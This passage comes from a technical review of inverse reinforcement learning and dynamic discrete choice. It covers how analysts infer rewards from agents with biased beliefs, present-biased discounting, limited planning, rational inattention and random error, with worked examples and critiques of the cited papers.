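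Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the expert's internal model b differ from the true dynamics p. They choose r and b to maximise the average, over all observed transitions, of

(19) log π(a|s; r,b) + λ log b(s'|s,a),

where π(a|s; r,b) comes from the soft Bellman equation with the internal model in place of the true dynamics. The first term measures how well the reward and internal model explain the expert's actions. The second measures how well the internal model predicts what happened next, and comes from a prior on the expert's accuracy. A high λ means that the analyst is confident that the expert understands the environment. With λ = 1, the formula is also the ordinary likelihood of actions and transitions for an expert who knows the true dynamics, as in Herman and colleagues' approach.

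Without the second term, high rewards and optimistic beliefs would again be indistinguishable. Wei and colleagues write that the prior reduces this ambiguity "to some extent".

With a flexible reward and plenty of data, the prior almost entirely determines which beliefs are recovered. By equation (10), some reward fits the choices perfectly whatever b is, so the first term in (19) cannot distinguish between internal models. The second term is largest when b equals p. For any λ above zero, the best solution therefore gives the expert correct beliefs about every action in the data, even if the expert was badly mistaken. Recovering a real mistake in this way requires restricting the reward, for example by assuming that it depends only on whether the expert has reached a goal.

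The main use that Wei and colleagues find for their method is in training policies that cope well with limited data. Their argument starts from the identity log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Adding this up along the expert's path, with discounting, gives

(20) E Σₜ βᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = E Σₜ βᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) − E V(s₀) + E Σₜ βᵗ⁺¹ Σₛ' [b(s'|sₜ,aₜ) − p(s'|sₜ,aₜ)] V(s').

The last part is the belief error from equation (7), averaged over the states and actions that the expert visits. A high λ keeps b accurate there, so this part is close to zero. The algorithm then maximises the reward the expert earned minus V(s₀), the value that an agent planning with the internal model expects at the start. It can do this by changing b so that V(s₀) falls. The data prevent this only for familiar states and actions, so the internal model becomes pessimistic about anything the expert never did. A policy trained against this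 model learns to stay where the data are reliable.

Earlier methods achieved similar caution by adding a hand-designed penalty for entering uncertain states. Without such a penalty, Wei and colleagues' algorithms outperformed the leading offline IRL methods of the time in MuJoCo, a physics simulator often used for robot control. Wei and colleagues also bound the gap between the learned policy's performance and the expert's. Errors in matching the expert's actions contribute to this bound in proportion to 1/(1 − β), while errors in the internal model contribute in proportion to 1/(1 − β)². For β = 0.95 these factors are 20 and 400, so an accurate model is very important.

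The pessimism is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the expert believed. The algorithm chooses the most pessimistic model that fits the recorded transitions, whether or not the expert was pessimistic. A driver who never takes a certain bridge may think it dangerous, or may have no reason to cross the river. The robust version of the algorithm would tend to attribute the same pessimistic belief about the bridge to both drivers.

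## Present bias and other non-standard discounting

The agents in the models so far may misjudge the world, but they all discount the future exponentially. A reward t periods away gets weight βᵗ, so each extra period of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. Many psychologists and economists think people give extra weight to whatever is immediate. An analyst who ignores this present bias makes errors beyond those described earlier from a wrong β, because present-biased agents make plans that they later abandon.

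### How a plan reverses itself

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Economists mostly use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with weights

1, κβ, κβ², κβ³, ...

The present-bias factor κ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies each future payoff once. If κ = 1, the agent discounts exponentially.

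*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the reversal with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, working out in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefit one period after the workout is 30. The person can also go home, either instead of joining or instead of exercising after joining, for a reward of 0. Take κ = 0.5 and β = 1. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6, so it is better than going home. Once the person is at the gym, the effort is immediate and no longer discounted, so the workout is worth −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 and going home is better. Hyperbolic weights with k = 1 give the same reversal, with values of 1 before joining and −1 at the gym. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind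 that never produces such a reversal.

The person's choice depends on whether they anticipate this. A naive agent assumes it will carry out its plan, so it joins and then goes home, for a total of −1. A sophisticated agent knows it would not exercise, so it never joins. Skalse and Abate add a resolute agent, which joins and then exercises because it sticks to the preferences it had at the start. With exponential discounting, all three behave the same way.

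Researchers disagree about how common present bias is. Skalse and Abate cite many behavioural studies in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does. But Andersen, Lau and Harrison estimated an average discount rate of 9 per cent and found no evidence of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and only modest evidence of other departures from a constant rate.

### Naivety as a false belief

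A naive agent may know the true transition probabilities for each action, so that b = p, and still have wrong beliefs about its future states. The state two periods from now depends on the agent's next choice, which it predicts wrongly. Rational expectations, in the narrow sense most DDC researchers use, therefore doesn't rule out naivety.

Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, a paper published in its final form in 2015, built this false belief into a DDC model. The agent chooses according to

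(21) Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + κβ Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) V(s'),

but expects its later selves to choose according to

(22) Q̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + κ̃β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) V(s').

Here κ̃ is the present bias that the agent expects of its later selves. It equals κ for a sophisticated agent, 1 for a completely naive one, and a value in between for a partially naive one. The long-run value V is discounted by β alone, since no later period is "the present" from today's point of view, but it is calculated on the assumption that later selves will act on equation (22).

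The observed choice probabilities π come from Q. The probabilities π̃ that the agent expects of its later selves come from Q̃ and are not observed directly. For a sophisticated agent, π̃ equals π, so an analyst can infer these expectations from the agent's observed choices. This is why most of the mathematical results cover only sophisticated agents.

### Mammograms and a disputed proof

Fang and Wang studied why nearly a quarter of American women did not have mammograms as advised, although the test is a cheap way to find breast cancer early. In their model, a woman decides every two years whether to have one. The drawbacks, mostly discomfort and worry, are immediate, while better chances of survival and good health come later.

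Fang and Wang used exclusion restrictions to separate discounting from reward. One of their variables is whether a woman's mother is still alive or died after the age of 70. By assumption, this affects the woman's future health but not how unpleasant she finds the test. If two women differ only in this respect and choose differently, the difference in their choices must come from how they weigh the future. Fang and Wang estimated κ at about 0.72 and κ̃ at about 0.99, which would mean that women are considerably biased towards the present and almost completely unaware of it. Earlier estimates of κ had relied on specific functional forms. For example, Fang and Dan Silverman estimated κ at 0.338 and β at 0.88 in a study of single mothers and welfare.

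Fang and Wang also claimed to prove that, given enough exclusion restrictions, almost any data from their model would uniquely determine κ, κ̃, β and the reward. Their proof uses a theorem about smooth functions, which implies that when there are more equations than unknowns, no parameter values fit for almost every conceivable data set. The true values must fit data that the model generated, and Fang and Wang concluded that no others do.

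Abbring and Daljord (2019) showed in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, published in the same journal in 2020, that this last step fails. "Almost every" allows exceptions of measure zero, and all the data sets that the model can produce are among them, so the theorem does not apply to those data sets. They illustrate this with two simple models, each of which almost any set of measurements would contradict. In the first, two measurements both equal an unknown a, so measurements that fit the model determine a. In the second, three measurements all equal a₁ + a₂, so measurements that fit determine only the sum, not a₁ or a₂ separately. Fang and Wang's argument applies equally to both models, so it cannot establish identification. Abbring and Daljord also point out that Fang and Wang never verified a rank condition that the theorem needs.

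They call the result "void" but stress that it is not false. The mammography estimates may be right, but this proof doesn't rule out other values of κ and κ̃ that fit the same choices equally well.

### Polynomial equations for κ and β

For sophisticated agents, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found a way to work out what the data determine. Take σ = 1 and an anchor action a₀ with a reward of zero. Let p̄(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) p(s'|s,a) be the probability of moving from s to s' given how the agent actually behaves. The long-run value then satisfies

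(23) V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + β Σₛ' [κ p(s'|s,a₀) + (1 − κ) p̄(s'|s)] V(s').

This equation reduces to the standard model's equation for V when κ = 1. If κ is below 1, it has an extra term, because today's self cares about what later selves will actually do and disagrees with them about how to weigh the consequences.

For any κ and β, equation (23) has a unique solution for V, and equation (21) then gives a unique reward that fits the choices exactly. Present bias therefore cannot be detected from choices alone, because exponential discounting with a suitable reward fits them equally well. But if the reward for some action is known to be the same in two states, subtracting one state's equation from the other's removes the reward and leaves a polynomial in κ and β whose coefficients come from the data. Two such restrictions give two polynomials, and unless these share a common factor, only finitely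 many pairs (κ, β) can satisfy both. With an infinite horizon and J states there are at most J² such pairs, and with a deadline the limit depends on the number of periods remaining.

A restriction can also link two dates, as in the example of the machine with a deadline. Suppose that the owner knows the breakdown risk of 0.1, has κ = 0.7 and β = 0.95, and gets the same rewards as before. The probabilities of continuing with a running machine are then as follows, compared with two exponential discounters:

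| Owner | Two months before the last | One month before the last | Last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, β = 0.95 | 77.9% | 70.4% | 54.1% |
| Exponential, β = 0.665 | 69.9% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| κ = 0.7, β = 0.95, sophisticated | 71.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| κ = 0.7, β = 0.95, naive | 71.7% | 65.8% | 54.1% |

An analyst who knows that the owner is sophisticated can recover both factors from the third row and the corresponding figures for broken machines. In the last month there is no future, so the log-odds of continuing, 0.163, equal the reward. A month earlier the log-odds are 0.656. The difference of 0.493 is κβ times the expected value of the next month's machine, 0.742, so κβ = 0.665. In the earliest month the log-odds are 0.927, which implies an expected long-run value of (0.927 − 0.163)/0.665 = 1.149. Without present bias, this value would be 1.019. By equation (23), the gap of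 0.130 equals (1 − κ)β times 0.457, the expected value from the last month after allowing for the chance that the owner quits first. So (1 − κ)β = 0.285. Adding κβ = 0.665 gives β = 0.95, and therefore κ = 0.665/0.95 = 0.7.

### Identified but hard to estimate

The table also shows how fragile this calculation is. The sophisticated owner and the impatient exponential owner in the second row differ in only one month, and by less than two percentage points. Telling them apart at the 5 per cent significance level would take about 2,500 owners, even if every other quantity were known exactly. If the analyst measured the continuation rate in the earliest month as 72.6 per cent when it was 71.6, the estimate of β would jump to 1.11 and that of κ would fall to 0.60, while their product stayed at 0.665.

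Abbring and colleagues also found that, in general, the product κβ can be estimated precisely but κ and β separately cannot, because they enter the equations almost interchangeably. The defining feature of present bias is preference reversal, such as choosing one apple today over two tomorrow but two apples in a year and a day over one in a year. Exclusion restrictions capture such reversals only indirectly, through the difference between two long sequences of expected choices. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for people who pay to restrict their own future options, which only someone who anticipates a reversal has reason to do. To their knowledge, no one had yet formally used such behaviour to identify a DDC model.

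Naivety is even harder to detect from data like those in the table, where the naive and sophisticated owners differ by 0.06 of a percentage point. In the gym example, naive and sophisticated people behaved completely differently because a person had to pay in advance for a plan they would later abandon. Data on such decisions are more likely to show who foresees their own behaviour. Abbring and Daljord describe the identification of partial naivety in the infinite-horizon model as an open question. Abbring and colleagues report that Mahajan and colleagues proved identification for a three-period model with particular exclusion restrictions.

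An estimate that ignores present bias can also be hard to interpret. Most DDC studies fix β between 0.9 and 0.99, according to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, but those that estimate it often find lower values. Daljord and colleagues estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41 from margarine purchases. Taken literally, this would make a payoff a year away worth practically nothing. The estimate would be less strange if it mostly reflected a low κ, with β close to 1. Abbring and colleagues extended the model to test this, assuming that the prices of other brands don't affect how much a household enjoys the one it buys. This assumption gave them 3,400 exclusion restrictions, but the public version of their paper leaves out the results because the data are proprietary.

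Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, obtained a stronger result for problems with a deadline. If rewards don't change over time and certain combinations of states and actions give equal rewards, the changes in a sophisticated agent's choices as the deadline approaches uniquely determine κ, β and the reward, with an explicit formula for the discount factors. The argument closely follows An, Hu and Xiao's, except that Tsubota assumes beliefs are correct and infers discounting, while they take discounting as known and infer beliefs.

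An analyst using either method can therefore mistake present bias for biased beliefs, or the reverse. Suppose the analyst assumes exponential discounting with β = 0.95 and tries to infer the beliefs of the present-biased owner in the third row. The last two months imply that the owner thinks the risk of a breakdown is 72 per cent, when the owner knows it is 10 per cent, so the present bias looks like extreme pessimism. In this case, An and colleagues' calculation from all three months gives a risk of only 6 per cent, so the analyst could notice that something is wrong, though not what.

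Liu and Lin (2026), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions*, applied the same differencing over time to the ordinary discount factor, without observing the deadline. In their simplest example, a firm decides whether to repair a machine that is either good or worn, and three dates are enough to express β as a ratio of known quantities. Larger problems can require more dates.

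They also tested how allowing for present bias affects the accuracy of estimates of β. They simulated agents with κ = 0.7 and β = 0.8 and compared three methods: their own and a standard maximum likelihood estimator, which both assume κ = 1, and a version of Tsubota's that estimates both factors. With a million simulated histories per sample, Tsubota's method had a smaller average error in β than the standard estimator, 0.034 against 0.049. But its estimates varied so much more between samples that its root mean squared error was larger, 0.109 against 0.083 for each of the other two. An analyst who needs only β, and not κ, could therefore get a more accurate estimate by wrongly assuming that there is no present bias, even with far more data than most studies have.

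Even exact knowledge of κ, β and the reward may not be enough to predict counterfactual behaviour. A sophisticated agent's behaviour is an equilibrium of a game between its present and future selves. Abbring and colleagues prove that the infinite-horizon game always has an equilibrium, but they cannot rule out multiple equilibria with different choice probabilities.

### What the reward says about other discount functions

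Skalse and Abate asked a related question about IRL. Suppose the analyst already knows how the agent discounts, whether it is naive, sophisticated or resolute, and exactly how it chooses in every state. Could the analyst use the inferred reward to work out what the agent would do with exponential discounting? Their answer is generally no. For every true reward there is another that produces exactly the same choices but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with factor γ, provided three conditions hold:

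- The problem always ends within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity, so values might not be finite otherwise.
- The agent's actions affect the probability of reaching at least one state before the end.
- The agent's weight on the next period's reward differs from γ.

Any quasi-hyperbolic agent with κ below 1 puts weight κβ on the next period, so it meets the last condition when γ equals its long-run factor β. If the next-period weight equals γ and only later weights differ, Skalse and Abate prove the result for some environments but not all.

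The reason is the same as in the earlier example of the detour. Suppose that κβ = 0.665 and β = 0.95, and that the agent's first decision is whether to take a job. Add a bonus of 66.5 for taking it and a penalty of 100 in the following period, whatever the agent does then. The two cancel out for the agent, which discounts the penalty to 66.5. By the long-run standard, the pair is worth 66.5 − 95 = −28.5, or +28.5 with the signs reversed. An observer therefore cannot tell from the agent's choices whether the job is good for it in the long run. These additions are a form of potential-based shaping, but they have no simple formula. A self one period earlier would value the pair at about −19 instead of zero, so Skalse and Abate have to work out the compensating changes backwards from the end of the problem.

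Despite its title, the theorem covers not only hyperbolic discounting but also an exponential agent whose discount factor differs from γ, a problem that Skalse and Abate had described before. The theorem matters more for present-biased people because analysts often want to know what they would choose without the bias.

An anchor would again remove the problem, because if quitting is worth zero in every state, the penalty of 100 cannot apply to someone who quits. Abbring and colleagues show that κ, β and an anchor determine a unique reward. This reward in turn determines the optimal policy under any other discount factor. As before, conclusions about that policy are only as reliable as the anchor.

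### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use a Bayesian model with a prior over an agent's reward, its beliefs about the world, the strength of its hyperbolic discounting, the randomness of its choices, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or free of present bias. They then calculate how probable each combination is given the agent's actions.

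The agents walk around a small grid with two branches of a Donut Store, a Vegetarian Cafe and a Noodle Shop. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be tempting at close range without being best overall. Alice sets out on the shortest path to the Cafe, passes a Donut Store on the way and goes in. This route makes little sense whichever place she prefers, since the other Donut Store was closer to where she started. Under the model, either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the Cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist them when she is close. Beth takes a longer route to the Cafe that avoids the Donut Store, as a sophisticated agent would. If the Noodle Shop is closed, Beth may instead have been heading there without knowing that.

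In another example, an agent ends up at the Donut Store twice and at the Cafe once. A model without present bias infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the visit to the Cafe as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the Cafe.

Evans and colleagues checked whether these inferences are sensible by asking people to explain the same behaviour. In one experiment, 120 subjects had already seen the agent choose the Cafe twice and knew that it had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 subjects without this background wrote their own explanations, mentioning false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than present bias. The model ranked the same three explanations highest. Present bias did worse in the model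 because it fits these routes only if the rewards lie in a narrow range.

The comparison for the agent with three visits is weaker evidence. Evans and colleagues report that 54 per cent of 50 subjects (27 people) thought the agent preferred the Cafe, a split that coin tosses could easily produce. The result still suggests that many people don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

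Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that the model is correct, since the agents were drawings with no real preferences to recover. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. Because several explanations fit most routes, the model's conclusions depend heavily on its prior. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of very random choices, the model assigned a higher probability to the agent preferring the Cafe.

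### Whose preferences count

Saying that Alice "really" prefers the Cafe favours the point of view of an earlier self, for whom the temptation is still in the future, over that of the self who faces it. Evans and colleagues do this by counting her undiscounted reward as her preference, and the DDC models do the same by leaving κ out of V.

One reason to favour that self is that the earlier selves agree with one another. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, every self before the day of the workout gives its effort and benefit the same relative weights, and only the self who has to exercise weighs them differently. Some people also endorse their earlier self's preference, like the smoker in Evans and colleagues' introduction who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A system that learned only from the smoker's choices would infer that the smoker values smoking and might help them smoke more.

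On the other hand, the self at the gym knows how hard the workout is and what it will gain, and it alone has to make the effort. The earlier selves may agree with one another only because they don't have to. Beth's detour shows that her earlier self wants to bind the later one, but we would expect that whichever of them is right. Choices show that the selves disagree, but not which one an adviser or a government should serve.

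Correcting naivety is easier to justify. The naive person joins the gym, never exercises and ends up with −1, while the sophisticated one does not join and gets 0. The self who bought the membership would have preferred 0, and the later self gains nothing from the purchase. Telling people how they are likely to behave can therefore help them by their own standards at both times, without anyone deciding how much the future should matter.

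## Limited planning, limited attention and random error

People also make mistakes for more ordinary reasons than present bias. They lose track of long plans, miss facts they could have checked, or make random errors. To allow for these mistakes, an analyst has to model how they arise. The models range from a single parameter for the overall amount of error to a neural network that represents a person's whole way of planning.

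### One number for random error

The most common rule is the softmax formula of equation (3), with the randomness interpreted as error rather than hidden payoffs. IRL researchers call 1/σ the rationality parameter. When it is zero, the agent picks at random, and as it grows, the agent's choices approach the optimal ones. With σ = 1, an agent picks the better of two actions 73 per cent of the time if it is better by one unit, and 95 per cent of the time if it is better by three.

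Choices determine only the ratio r/σ, so an analyst can estimate the rationality parameter only if something else, such as cash prizes, fixes the scale of the reward. The analyst must also assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on how much value the mistake loses. Under these conditions, σ can account for slips, lapses of attention and small considerations missing from the model.

Softmax cannot account for a mistake that someone makes consistently, because it always gives the better of two actions a higher probability when σ is positive. Suppose a commuter takes the slower of two routes on 70 per cent of days because they have never worked out that the other is quicker. An analyst using softmax must conclude that the commuter prefers the slower route by σ log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85σ, and more data showing the same behaviour would make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

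Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out another problem with softmax. Its probabilities depend on the true value of each action, but not on how hard that value is to work out. They describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one in a maze where both are easy to find. In a second maze, the orange star takes a harder search to find, and the agent heads for the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is not any longer. The values are the same in both mazes, so softmax predicts the same behaviour in both, for any reward and any σ.

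### Limits on planning

A simple model of limited planning lets the agent look only h periods ahead, counting the present one. Starting from V₀(s) = 0, the agent computes

(24) Qₖ(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) Vₖ₋₁(s')

for k = 1, 2, ..., h, getting each Vₖ from Qₖ by equation (2), and then acts on Q_h. The analyst estimates h along with the reward, and has to assume that the agent gives no weight at all to anything further away.

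In the machine example, an owner who always looks three months ahead behaves every month like the earlier owner with three months left before closing. This owner continues with a running machine 77.9 per cent of the time, whereas one who planned without limit would do so 90 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes unlimited planning would infer a reward of −0.09 for continuing, when the true reward is 0.163. The analyst would also overestimate the owner's response to news. If the owner learned that the breakdown risk had risen from 0.1 to 0.4, the owner would continue 74 per cent of the time, but the analyst would predict 70 per cent, a fall twice as large as the real one.

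People don't all plan equally far ahead, and the same person may think harder about some decisions than others. Jacob and colleagues therefore give each person or group i a probability distribution Pᵢ(k) over planning budgets:

(25) π(a|s) = Σₖ Pᵢ(k) πₖ(a|s; r),

where πₖ gives the choice probabilities of an agent who stops planning after k steps. The analyst picks the reward and the budget distributions that make the observed actions most likely. Running a separate search for every possible budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use "anytime" algorithms, which build each step's answer on the one before. A single run to the largest budget then supplies the answers for all the smaller ones. The price is that the analyst must know which algorithm the agent uses.

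Jacob and colleagues first tested the budget model on simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. It predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves in new positions, compared with 20 per cent for softmax and 16 per cent for a model that always searched 20 steps ahead. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. Conditions were ideal because the same model had generated the data, yet more than half of its predictions were wrong. They attribute this to errors in the inferred rewards, though the agents also chose partly at random, which no model could have predicted.

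Data from people gave much smaller gains. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. A literal speaker does no planning and uses a word that fits the colour, while one who thinks about the listener might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is also purple. From 46,994 rounds, Jacob and colleagues inferred that the weakest pairs of players were always literal and that stronger pairs sometimes thought about the listener. But the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0 per cent of the time, against 83.9 per cent for softmax. When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty instead of skill, the budget model was right 82.7 per cent of the time, less often than softmax (83.5 per cent) or a model with no reasoning about the listener.

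In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The model predicted about 44.2 per cent of human moves, compared with 42.1 per cent for a network that imitates people without searching, and between 43.6 and 43.8 per cent for models with a fixed budget or a different adjustable search setting. The fitted budgets are more persuasive than these accuracies because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, although the fitting procedure did not force this pattern. Chess is a weak test of how well the method infers rewards, because the players' goal of winning is already known.

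### Paying for information

A person may also plan well but lack information that would take effort to get. In models of rational inattention, the agent decides how much to find out by weighing better decisions against the effort of attention. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay worked out what this implies for a single choice.

Let x stand for facts that the agent doesn't know, and let G(x) be the probability it assigns to them beforehand. Before acting, the agent can choose any signal about x, however detailed or vague. Getting a signal lowers the agent's payoff by λ times the amount by which the signal is expected to reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy. (In this section, λ is the payoff lost per unit of information.) This loss is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the agent would have to ask.

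The solution takes three steps:

1. An agent would never pay to distinguish two signals that lead to the same action. The signal might as well be a recommended action, so the agent in effect chooses π(a|x) directly.
2. Let π₀(a) = Σₓ G(x) π(a|x) be the overall probability of action a before the agent learns anything. The agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times the information that its actions carry about x, which is Σₓ G(x) Σₐ π(a|x) log[π(a|x)/π₀(a)].
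3. The first-order condition is r(x,a) + λ log π₀(a) − λ log π(a|x) = η(x), where η(x) ensures that the probabilities sum to one.

Rearranging gives

(26) π(a|x) = π₀(a) exp(r(x,a)/λ) / Σₐ' π₀(a') exp(r(x,a')/λ).

Equation (26) is the softmax formula with each action weighted by how attractive it looked in advance. If all actions looked equally attractive, the weights are equal and it becomes ordinary softmax, with λ in place of σ.

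Unequal weights allow for systematic mistakes. Suppose a manager earns one unit for keeping a sound engine or replacing a faulty one, and nothing for a wrong decision. The manager knows that 80 per cent of engines are sound, and λ is 0.5. Solving equation (26) together with the definition of π₀ shows that the manager keeps 98 per cent of the sound engines but replaces only 47 per cent of the faulty ones. Keeping is usually right, so the manager doesn't look closely enough to catch most of the faulty engines. If the manager expected more than 88 per cent of engines to be sound, inspecting them would not be worth the effort. An analyst who fitted ordinary softmax to these choices would conclude that the manager slightly prefers keeping a faulty engine to replacing it.

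The weights also change how people respond to new options. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a train or a red bus, and the company adds a blue bus the traveller knows is exactly as fast as the red one. Ordinary softmax gives each option a third, so the bus share rises to two thirds. A rationally inattentive traveller treats the two buses as one option, so the bus share stays at half. Matějka and McKay show that adding an option can even make an existing one more likely to be chosen, because it changes what is worth finding out. This cannot happen in models where each option has its own random value.

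### What choices reveal about attention

Taking logarithms of equation (26) for two actions and subtracting gives

(27) log[π(a|x)/π(a'|x)] = log[π₀(a)/π₀(a')] + [r(x,a) − r(x,a')]/λ.

Facts that the agent has to investigate affect only the last term, because the agent settles π₀ before learning them. In the example, the advantage of keeping an engine falls from 1 when it is sound to −1 when it is faulty, and the log-odds of keeping it fall from 4.13 to 0.13. An analyst who knows these payoffs can therefore divide the first fall by the second to get λ = 2/4 = 0.5, without knowing how common the manager thought faults were.

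*Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) develops this into general results for choices among at least three options. It divides each payoff into a part the agent knows beforehand, such as a price, and a part the agent has to investigate. If agents don't differ in ways the analyst can't observe, sufficiently varied data identify both the investigated part and the cost of information, once the analyst fixes the units. This holds even if the agent's initial beliefs are wrong and the analyst doesn't know them.

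The part the agent already knows is harder to identify, because a known price affects the weights π₀ as well as the payoff. An analyst who knows the agent's initial beliefs can calculate and remove the effect on the weights. Otherwise, the analyst must restrict how the known part depends on the data, but can then recover the beliefs too.

Unobserved differences between people weaken these results. The investigated part is still identified, but only if the analyst knows part of the formula for the cost of information. For the known part, Kristensen and Zhu have no general result when the agent's beliefs are unknown, although their method works if those beliefs are close enough to the truth. In every case, the analyst must know which facts people already know and which they have to look up, and Kristensen and Zhu leave open how to learn this from data. Their results also cover only single choices,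 so they don't yet apply to someone like Harold Zurcher, who could learn about an engine over many months.

### Testing for rational inattention on YouTube

Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, ask whether any reward function and any cost of information could explain a set of choices. They build on two conditions from Caplin, Dean and Martin. One is that people use the information they have as well as possible. For any action a that they take and any alternative a',

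(28) Σₓ P(x|a) [r(x,a) − r(x,a')] ≥ 0,

where P(x|a) is how often the facts are x when people take action a. The other condition concerns information itself. Let W(k,w) be the best expected reward in problem w using the information gathered for problem k. For two problems, the condition is

(29) W(1,1) + W(2,2) ≥ W(1,2) + W(2,1),

so swapping information between the problems cannot raise the total reward. Some reward and some cost of information explain the choices if, and only if, both conditions hold.

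Hoiles and colleagues applied this test to about 140,000 videos from 2007 to 2015. They treated the users who commented on each of 18 categories, such as gaming or news, as one agent. The unknown fact was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The six possible actions combined few or many comments with a negative, neutral or positive balance of likes and dislikes. When they compared categories in pairs and allowed any cost of information, 45 of the 153 pairs passed, which were all the pairs among ten categories that together contain 90 per cent of the videos. With the entropy cost that leads to equation (26), only two categories passed.

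Hoiles and colleagues conclude that commenting is approximately rational even in the categories that failed, because the average shortfall was only 0.0012 relative to the size of the estimated rewards. But the pairs that passed did so by an average of only 0.007, even with the reward function that gave the widest margin. A reward that is the same for every action trivially satisfies both conditions, so passing by a small margin is weak evidence of rationality.

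Hoiles and colleagues infer that users prefer to comment on popular videos, but their choice of variables makes this result harder to interpret. A video that more people watch will collect more comments even if each viewer is no more inclined to write one. An explanation based on a single agent's rewards and attention can't separate the number of viewers from their preferences.

### What the right model of error is worth

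Chan and colleagues, who gave the example of the optimist near a hole, tested how often biased agents reveal more about their rewards than rational agents do. They used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. They simulated agents with eight kinds of bias at various strengths, calculated the exact posterior probability of each reward, and recorded the probability of the true one.

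Seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the agent's behaviour was more informative than optimal behaviour. They included softmax noise, optimism, short-sightedness of two kinds, hyperbolic discounting, and caring about the best moment of an experience instead of the total. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses based on prospect theory. With 30 observed steps, the most informative agent was an optimist who replaced the true probabilities p(s'|s,a) with ones proportional to

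(30) p(s'|s,a) exp(ω[r(s,a,s') + βV(s')]),

with ω = 3.16. Next came an agent who raised every probability to the power 0.1 and rescaled the results, so that all the possible outcomes seemed almost equally likely. Softmax noise with a rationality parameter of 10 was third.

Noise helps because how often someone picks the worse of two actions reveals how much better the other one is. Someone who always picks the better action doesn't reveal this. Chan and colleagues prove that in some two-action problems, softmax choices identify the reward completely if the analyst knows σ, while optimal choices reveal nothing about it.

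They found the same effect in a driving simulation where a car merges between two others and the driver has one of four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the analyst gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough and merged normally otherwise, which raised the gain to 0.70.

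The comparison with perfect optimality overstates how useful biases are in practice, because most analysts already assume some randomness, and softmax noise was more informative than most of the other biases in the random problems.

The losses from using the wrong model were much larger than these gains. When Chan and colleagues treated every biased agent as a softmax agent with a rationality parameter of 10, their inferences were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept the original probabilities. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward because it cannot see a larger one further away. An analyst who assumes softmax would conclude that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

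In many cases, an analyst who assumed the right bias but the wrong strength, or who confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor, still did better than one who assumed softmax. However, each simulated agent had only one bias, and people may have several that interact.

### Learning the planner from data

Analysts rarely know which bias they are dealing with, so they might try to learn it. Shah and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used a neural network f_θ that takes a map w and a reward r and returns choice probabilities. For many maps wᵢ with observed policies πᵢ, the analyst looks for network weights θ and rewards rᵢ that minimise

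(31) Σᵢ L(f_θ(wᵢ, rᵢ), πᵢ),

where L measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the observed ones. The layers of the network perform something like repeated Bellman updates, but training decides the details.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out doing this with no assumptions, since some planner fits any reward. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the agent plans in the same way in all similar environments. They note that even this is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It is also not enough, because a planner that minimises the negative of the true reward would still fit every map. Each of their two algorithms adds a further assumption:

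- **Some rewards are known.** The first algorithm trains the planner on 7,000 maps where the analyst knows the agent's reward. It then holds the planner fixed and infers the reward on 1,000 others.
- **The agent is close to optimal.** The second trains the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 observed policies.

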